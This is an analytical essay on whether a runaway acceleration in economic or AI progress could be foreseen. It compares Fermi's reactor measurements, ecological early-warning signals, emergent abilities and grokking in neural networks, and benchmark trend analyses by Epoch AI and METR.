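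The evidence for a broad acceleration holds up despite these doubts. Kremer calculates that population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Large errors in the early figures would not remove differences of that size. But the data are too sparse to show whether growth sped up continuously or in steps, and these two patterns imply very different amounts of warning.

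### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern statistics rather than ancient history. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He first considered whether people might spend ever more on the products that improve fastest, which would raise overall growth. But the sectors whose prices fell fastest were taking a slightly smaller share of spending.

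Nordhaus's main model concerns production. It assumes that computers and software (information capital) can replace labour easily enough that businesses use ever more of them as the technology improves. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour must be above 1. Information capital then accounts for a growing share of production. Since the economy can also produce more of this capital, output grows faster and faster, even if the technology improves at a constant rate. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

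The model implies six tests, which Nordhaus applied mainly to American data up to the mid-2010s.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Passed, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
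| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio slowly fell |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Passed, but over a century from dominance |
| Industries outside information technology show rapid gains that official figures for computing had missed | Failed: no broad acceleration |

The 80% level matters because growth in the simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. Nordhaus reached 2100 by assuming the share would keep rising by roughly half a percentage point a year. A faster rise would bring the date forward, and he was not sure why the share was rising. The results were worse in an earlier version of the paper, where the evidence had the wrong sign for four of six predictions, according to the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*.

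These tests suit a slow version of the steepening account, in which machines gradually replace labour and the statistics change over decades. They are much less informative about Hanson's kind of transition, because a new sector could double every few weeks and still be too small to affect national productivity or capital's share of income. A failed test in 2015 was therefore good evidence against an explosion already under way, but told researchers little about whether one might start in 2041.

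The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues Nordhaus's tests, following his six indicators and setting rules for judging how strongly each one points to a takeoff. It records these judgments over time so that readers can compare them with longer trends. The lab warns that positive signals would be consistent with explosive growth driven by AI but would not prove that it was coming.

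Productivity is the most disputed of the six. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who argued that AI was already contributing a great deal because output in American information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts US productivity growth at about 1.9% in 2025, just below the long-run average of 2%. It also cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of economic growth in the first half of that year. Such spending can raise information capital's share of all capital, and so help pass one of Nordhaus's tests, before it raises productivity.

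## Experiments on finding a hidden threshold before it is crossed

Nobody can rerun economic history to test whether better measurements in 1750 would have given warning of industrial growth. In a laboratory, however, people can deliberately push a system towards a threshold and take measurements along the way. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor did this in Chicago in 1942 because they needed to predict when the chain reaction would start.

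### The first nuclear reactor

The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks and uranium lumps, which Enrico Fermi's team stacked in layers. Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, and each of these may split an atom and release more. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, and k is below 1, then every original neutron accounts for a total of

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

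A bigger pile has a higher k because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. As in Yudkowsky's comparison, M is only 10 at k = 0.90 but 100 at k = 0.99, so the neutron count is a poor gauge of how close the pile is to the threshold. The inverse, 1/M, is a much better gauge because it equals 1 − k, so it falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when the reaction can sustain itself. In an example from the US Department of Energy's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces 2,500 a second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986, so 1/M is 0.4 and then 0.014. Operators usually don't know how strong their neutron source is, so they divide an early count by the current one instead, as the department's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains.

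Fermi's team had to adapt the method to a pile that was still growing. Every night they left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This reading would have risen with the size of the pile in any case. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, if k would only just reach 1 in an infinitely large pile, the reading would grow as the square of the radius. The team therefore divided the radius squared by the reading. A constant result would have meant that no pile of this material, however large, could sustain a reaction.

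*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports all the figures below except those in the last column. That column shows the layer at which the ratio would reach zero if it followed a straight line through each pair of successive rows.

| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
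| 23 | 119 | 294 | 47 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | Rises without limit | – | – |

The critical layer was about the 56th. Up to layer 47, the foil reading grew by 11 to 14% a layer, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. Someone who extended that trend would have expected about 5,700 counts a minute at layer 56 and no runaway. But the ratio was visibly falling toward zero from the first few readings. It didn't fall in a straight line, so early forecasts put the critical layer several layers too low, which was safer than putting it too high.

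The calculations made before construction had overestimated the size the pile needed, and it became critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. A team that relied on those estimates and took no readings would have built past the threshold. Fermi's team could also hold the reaction back with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Well before layer 56, they put the strips into slots in the pile and removed them once a day to see how close it was to the critical point. They stopped one layer past that point. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled roughly every minute.

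It rose that slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons come out late. The delay also made the pile take longer to settle the closer it was to the threshold. Fermi gave the settling time as about four hours with one control strip a centimetre from the critical position.

### Slow recovery before a tipping point

Many other things respond more slowly near a threshold, and some ecologists hope to use this as a warning even where they can't calculate the threshold. For example, a population with a stable size might suffer a small random disturbance every day, with a fraction *a* of any deviation remaining the next day. A disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its original size in a little over three days when *a* is 0.5, 22 days when *a* is 0.9, and 229 days when *a* is 0.99. When *a* reaches 1, the population never returns to its original size, and the stable state no longer exists.

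Disturbances that last longer accumulate. The variance of the population (a measure of how widely it swings) is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the daily disturbances, a factor of 1.3 at *a* = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Each day's value also becomes more like the previous day's, so the correlation between them, or autocorrelation, rises towards 1. Researchers call this pattern critical slowing down. The critical value of *a* is 1 whatever the mechanism, so in principle an observer needs only a long enough record.

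Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the idea on yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so they feed one another, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every population, for example 1 part in 750, into fresh sugar solution. This dilution acted as a death rate, and only populations above a critical density survived it. Heavier dilution lowered the stable density and raised the critical density, until the two met at a dilution factor of somewhat over 1,600 and every population collapsed.

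They then watched at least 46 identical populations for five days at each of several dilutions. The swings in population size began to grow at a dilution of around 1,000, well short of the collapse. They grew more than fourfold relative to the average population, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. After a one-day salt shock, populations at low dilutions recovered but those at higher dilutions went extinct, which confirmed that the populations had become fragile. The swings did not become more lopsided, although this had been proposed as another warning signal.

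The experiment's conditions were about as favourable as possible. Dai and colleagues had already mapped the threshold, and they held each population at a fixed distance from it while they collected data. Someone watching a single lake or industry has only one record, and the conditions pushing that lake or industry towards its threshold keep changing.

### True and false alarms in lakes

Lakes are a harder test, but the method has worked in at least one. On 1 June 2015 researchers began adding phosphorus and nitrogen every day to Peter Lake, in Michigan, to make algae bloom. They left neighbouring Paul Lake alone for comparison. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) reports that the researchers stopped on 29 June because rising autocorrelation had given a warning. The University of Virginia, whose scientist Michael Pace led the study, reported that the warnings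 came more than two weeks ahead of a bloom. Algae growth fell quickly once the nutrients stopped, while a third lake that kept receiving them developed a large bloom.

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six such experiments, in which warnings came between 1 and 61 days before a bloom, with one miss. A day's notice is of little use, and the signals did not indicate how soon the bloom would come. The choice of statistic also matters. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compared alarms in fertilised lakes with alarms in lakes where nothing was changing. Alarms based on the size of the swings were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in the fertilised lakes. Alarms based on autocorrelation, the signal that had worked in Peter Lake, were no more common in the fertilised lakes than in the undisturbed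 ones.

In all these experiments, the researchers had the advantage of knowing that they were pushing the lake towards a bloom. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, removed that advantage by using monitoring records from nine lakes around the world. They treated plant and animal plankton in each lake as separate cases, and judged that only four of the 18 had gone through the kind of tipping point that theory expects a lake to slow down before reaching. Other lakes had changed abruptly for other reasons. If the nutrient supply itself jumps, or one freak year pushes a lake into a new state, there is no gradual loss of stability to detect.

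O'Brien and colleagues also favored the signals by using the data preparation that worked best for each method. The most successful method was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and in both cases the margin of error included 50%, the score for guessing. A machine-learning detector caught 92% of the tipping points in monthly data but correctly dismissed only 20% of the records without one. The study had 44 records of plankton that tipped and 242 of plankton that didn't. On that mix, a detector with those rates would raise about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones, so about 17% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm for every record. When its input was rescaled, the same detector instead missed nearly every tipping point.

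Cruder warning signs may exist. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a lake whose sediment shows that it flickered between clear and murky water for years before it turned murky for good. But people can recognise flickering only if they already know what the second state looks like.

### Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Neural networks are better suited to experiments than lakes because researchers can train the same network many times and inspect every number inside it. The most familiar thresholds concern size. As developers train language models with more computing power, the models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, falls along a smooth and predictable curve. But in 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a seemingly arbitrary scale, then improved abruptly.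 This kind of hidden threshold is unusual because researchers can measure the driving quantity, the loss, and only its critical value is unknown.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of score. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets a point only if every step is right, and errors are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

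| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

On a test of 200 such tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.70 or lower would most likely score zero. Scores would stay at or near zero for years and then climb steeply, even if accuracy per step had risen evenly throughout. Anyone who had recorded accuracy per step could have estimated when the scores would start to climb, so it plays the same role here as the inverse count did in Chicago.

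This shows that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. The jump still matters, because a customer who needs all 20 steps done correctly will find a model that succeeds 82% of the time far more useful than one that succeeds 1% of the time, however smoothly the model improved. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, but they also found cases that the scoring objection doesn't explain. They rescored two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and CommonsenseQA (questions on everyday knowledge), by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount, however small. Performance on both still stayed flat and then turned upwards. The objection has therefore held up for some jumps but not all, and a better score can't be relied on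 to reveal every threshold in advance.

### Predicting the jump from smaller models

Once a model has started to improve at a task, forecasting is fairly easy. OpenAI has predicted a large model's performance using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Before that, every model scores the same as a random guesser, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Snell and colleagues found a way round this. They fine-tuned weak models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task in question. A fine-tuned model still shows the flat stretch and the upturn, but the upturn comes at a weaker level of general ability, and the more examples the model gets, the earlier it comes. The researchers could therefore measure where the upturn fell with thousands of examples, then with hundreds, and extend the pattern down to the handful that a user might put in a prompt. They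 fitted the curve

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the upturn happens, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. (This k has nothing to do with neutrons.)

To test the method, the researchers used versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The model had 3 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. These versions scored at or near chance on four tests. The researchers used only their results to predict where models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would begin to succeed, and all four predictions were close to the true point. They then discarded the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

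| Test | Extra computing power between the last model needed for the forecast and the jump |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If developers quadrupled the size of their training runs every year, the first two would give about a year's warning and the last less than six months. OpenAI's thousandfold range would give five years, but it is available only after the upturn. The forecasts were also less consistent than the table suggests. On GSM8K, one attempt narrowly failed even though an attempt with weaker models had succeeded.

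Models had already crossed all four thresholds when Snell and colleagues predicted them. They made one forecast about a model that didn't exist, estimating that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest model in the series had 70 billion, so nobody could check the forecast. They don't know why fine-tuning shifts the upturn, and they warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also needs a named task with examples to train on, so it can't predict an ability that nobody thought to test.

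### Grokking

Some neural networks improve suddenly during training, with no change in size. A small network learning arithmetic may memorise all its training examples within a few hundred steps but still fail on new ones, then suddenly get the new ones right thousands of steps later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Before the jump, the network scores perfectly on the training examples and poorly on new ones. A network that will never learn the general rule has the same scores, so the jump can't be foreseen from outside.

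Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looked for a warning sign inside the network. A network learns by adjusting its parameters after each small batch of examples. Xu applied two batches in one order, then went back to the same starting point and applied them in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two results. The gap is zero if the order makes no difference, and large if the effect of each adjustment depends heavily on the ones before it. Xu counted a warning when the gap exceeded ten times its early level and passed a fixed minimum.

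The measure rose before grokking on two different tasks. In one, networks with about 1.5 million parameters learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and the measure gave a usable warning in 11 of those. In the other, much smaller networks learned from only 50 examples to track how deeply brackets were nested, and the measure gave a warning in all 15 runs that grokked. In earlier runs on arithmetic, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. Another measure, based on how far training moves the parameters along a single direction, changed before grokking in the arithmetic and bracket tasks but after it in the command task.

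Xu also tested disturbances that widened the gap. They made networks grok about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets, but made no difference in arithmetic. Blocking the part of the learning process at right angles to the main path delayed or prevented grokking on every task. The measure's link to grokking is therefore more than a coincidence, although the measure is evidently not the whole cause.

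It is less clear how useful the warning would be. In the slowest runs it came when only 3 to 10% of the time to grokking had passed, which Xu counts as a long lead. But someone who saw a warning at step 5,000 could conclude only that grokking might come somewhere between about step 50,000 and step 167,000. The formula Xu fitted to the command task doesn't resolve this uncertainty. It sets the lead time at 0.149 times the grokking time raised to the power 1.18. For the slowest run, which grokked after about 115,000 steps, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the run itself.

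False alarms are a bigger problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that no combination of these measures could tell in advance which arithmetic operations would lead to grokking and which wouldn't. The size of the gap separated the two groups only in retrospect. So the signal can help predict when a network will grok only if researchers already know that it will.

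Other work borrows from physics. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes a quantity that marks the network's internal reorganisation as it happens. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a more awkward result for forecasters. It treats the unsuccessful network as a ball stuck in a shallow dip. Learning from small random batches shakes the ball until a run of lucky shakes throws it out. In this model, the logarithm of the typical waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Leaving constants aside, doubling the batch size therefore squares the wait, so 1,000 steps might become a million.

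If the escape model is right, someone could understand the mechanism exactly and still be unable to predict the step at which a given network will jump, much as physicists know the half-life of radium but not when a particular atom will decay. Xu's results suggest that the jump has a more visible build-up. Each account could be true of different networks, and the escape model's predictions about depth and batch size still need testing on the standard grokking tasks. Xu's evidence all comes from tiny networks trained with unusually strong pressure to keep their parameters small, which was needed to make them grok in a reasonable time, so it gives weak grounds for expecting the same signals in a commercial language model.

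### Could anyone take such a reading of AI research?

Warnings worked when researchers knew what kind of event to expect and could measure a quantity that changed before it happened. Fermi's team knew that the threshold was at k = 1, Snell and colleagues knew which test they were forecasting, and the researchers at Peter Lake knew how nutrients affect algae. Without that knowledge, similar measurements produced unreliable alarms, as in the records of nine lakes and the arithmetic tasks that might or might not lead to grokking.

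The feedback loop in AI-driven research is something of a mechanism, and its critical value is 1, as it was in the pile. But nobody has shown that the feedback models are right. The obvious precursor is Burtsev's reproduction number, which would correspond to k.

Fermi's plot would be harder to use for AI. The uranium emitted neutrons spontaneously at a rate the team could allow for, so a rising count meant rising multiplication. In AI, the equivalent supply is the work of human researchers and the computers they buy, and companies keep adding to both. Suppose k stayed at 0.5 while a company doubled its staff and computers every year, and its output of improvements doubled with them. The inverse of output would go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A line through the first two points would reach zero the following year, which would wrongly suggest a runaway even though the loop was no closer to sustaining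 itself. To avoid this error, a company would have to separate the improvements due to AI from those that people would have made anyway.

Accurate readings of k would also arrive late. If k were 0.9 and each round took six months, only about four of the eventual ten improvements would exist after two years, and an observer who assumed the effect was complete would estimate k at about 0.76. The physicists could wait a few hours for their pile to settle, and they could put the cadmium back in while they thought about the result. It is unclear what would serve the same purpose as the cadmium in an industry of competing companies.

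Critical slowing down fits even less well, because it applies to systems near a stable state, and AI research is growing. Researchers could instead measure how long progress takes to return to its trend after an unexpected boost, since the effects should last longer as k approaches 1. The estimate would be very rough, because there are only a handful of boosts to study and new funding keeps arriving.

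The methods developed for language models look more practical. Research is a long chain of steps, so an AI system might fail at whole projects for years while its reliability on each step improved. A company that scored the steps separately would notice the improvement before whole projects began to succeed. It could also fine-tune its present models on research tasks and look for an early upturn in performance, as Snell and colleagues did with school mathematics. That might give several months' notice that AI was about to become capable of doing research. But fine-tuning doesn't measure how fast research is getting harder, which also affects whether each advance would then speed up the next.

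## Tests for acceleration in published AI results

Many AI models take the same public tests, called benchmarks, so anyone can check whether scores are rising faster than they used to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of what models can do and compared how well the curves predicted later results.

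### Four measures and eight curves

The first measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line. The third measure combines several mathematics tests. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

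To combine tests of different difficulty, Epoch gave each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a steepness a. It chose the values that best matched the record of which models had answered which questions correctly. In the mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Epoch then rescaled the abilities to match its main index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

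| Curve | Score at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, then a new constant rate |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
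| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate rises, how fast depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score reaches infinity at t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies train them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models.

Epoch scored the curves by how well they predicted later results. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured the errors on later ones, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also left out one model at a time (or a tenth of the data, when it used daily values) to see whether a different curve would score best.

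Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models matched the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 results showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted them best. The test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up.

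### One step or a steepening curve

The same scores can therefore support very different forecasts. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for 18 months and by 16 points a year for the next 18. With t in years, the quadratic 4t + 2.67t² and the hyperbola 216/(6 − t) − 36 both match the index's total rise at the start, middle and end of those three years.

| Year | Broken line | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
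|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 3.5 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 52 | 59 | 72 |
| 5 | 68 | 87 | 180 |
| 6 | 84 | 120 | Infinite |

During the first three years, the curves are never more than 2.5 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in real scores. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Six months after the data end, the hyperbola is 6 points above the broken line, still less than the width of that interval. After another six months the gap is 20 points, which would be easy to see.

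If the steepening account is right, the curve that bent in 2024 should keep bending. If instead a new training method caused a one-time change in the rate, the new rate should hold until something else changes it. The sudden-acceleration account also predicts a rate that changes without any sign in the earlier scores, though the change here is small. The hidden-threshold account could fit too, if reasoning training began to help only once the underlying models were good enough.

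The reasoning split describes the change well but could not have given warning of it. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted a separate trend line to them that summer. The date of the change is also uncertain. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index rose by 90% in April 2024, months before those models appeared, and that growth in time horizons rose by 40% in October. Either something else had already sped up progress or the data can't date the change to within half a year.

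A better test is whether progress has sped up again among reasoning models alone. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is some evidence for the steepening account, but it is only one record. The 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took nearly 14 months, and the 20 from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2 took just under 12. A three-point error in Gemini 3 Pro's score would be enough to remove the difference.

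### METR's time horizons

METR's measure has a more concrete meaning than an index. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The chance p that an agent succeeds at a task of t minutes follows a curve of the form

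log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be well above or below one half. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

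In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
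| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times get shorter down each column, as expected under the steepening account, and the figure of about four months comes from the models since 2023. But the periods overlap, and the most recent one contains few models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but saw no very large jumps.

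Part of the later speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The larger task set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend in difficulty.

The growth rate is less sensitive than the time horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several corrections and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. However, if the people who tried the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, the error would grow with task difficulty and change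 the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore goes from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain. When they estimated ability directly from the pattern of successes and rescaled the results, these closely matched METR's published points, so the overall trend holds. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with time in the same way for longer tasks. A future bend in the curve could therefore reflect a change in how hard longer tasks are for AI, rather than a change in how fast models are improving.

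### When models outgrow the test

The longest task in the 228-task set takes a person about 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If horizons double every 131 days, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress, so an acceleration over a few months could easily go undetected.

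Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also doubts that the measure is still meaningful at such lengths. A team can usefully divide a month's work into smaller jobs, but not the steps of fixing one bug. If every long project were just a collection of 80-hour tasks, an AI that could reliably do those could make progress on a project of any size. Its measured horizon might then rise sharply after only a small gain in ability. Cotra expects dividing projects this way to work only in part, because someone still has to split up the work and keep the whole project in mind.

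In November 2026, METR replaced the ageing test with an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Exponential growth, however fast, would not warn of a singularity unless the growth rate itself were rising.

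Models did worse on work that needed judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the best had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

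In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced a much stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had made about six months of progress in two months, based on its internal capabilities index. People had to decide how much one new data point should change their view of the trend.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on a report by Anthropic, describes how the company divided the slope of its index after a chosen earlier model by the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress after the break was 1.86 times as fast as before. With the break at Opus 4.6, the ratio was 4.28, but the later slope then depended almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. That model's score was also less certain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

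Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the trend of Epoch's public index. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that these estimates used Anthropic's own scores and only converted them for comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. Both readings could be right, since Anthropic was behind on the public index and may have been catching up. The result also varied by subject. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

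Forecasts of Claude Mythos's time horizon differed just as much. Donahue (2026) predicted 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, using general capability scores that very closely tracked METR's results across 14 reasoning models. Todd expected around 40 hours from a similar comparison with Anthropic's index. If time horizons double every 131 days, the two forecasts are nearly six months of progress apart. METR could not determine which was closer. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

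Todd considered four explanations. The first was that the result was a fluke, or that Anthropic had caught up with its competitors. The second was that Anthropic had used an unusually large training run, which would bring progress forward but could not be repeated at the same rate. Todd's evidence for this was that the model cost about five times as much to use. If either explanation is right, later models should fall back towards the old trend. The third was that AI had learned general skills for long tasks, and the fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to produce the jump. If either of these is right, further gains above the trend should follow. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible and suggested watching the next one or two major releases.

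The next releases were hard to interpret too. Claude Opus 4.7 followed within days, and Anthropic reported that it was back on the old trend. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it could not show how fast the best models were improving. *How good is Mythos?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggests that the gains were not limited to Anthropic.

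By November the case for acceleration no longer depended on one model. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025. The people who suspected an acceleration in April may have been right, but Mythos Preview alone was not enough evidence to establish it.

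### Other ways for a benchmark series to mislead

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. If a company that used to publish one large improvement a year starts publishing four smaller ones, the public record stays closer to the best model the company has. Epoch AI allowed for this by also drawing straight lines between successive records and giving every day equal weight. It then repeated the analysis with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held, so the pace of releases is unlikely to explain the acceleration it found.

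The choice of subjects is harder to correct for. The three measures that sped up in Epoch's comparison concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them easy to use for reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from companies shifting effort towards the abilities that benchmarks measure. Conversely, an acceleration in judgement or original research could go unnoticed because few long-running tests cover them.

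The ranking of models can differ even between programming and mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. With a different mix of subjects in the index, Fable could have come first, and the latest gain could have been dated to a different release.

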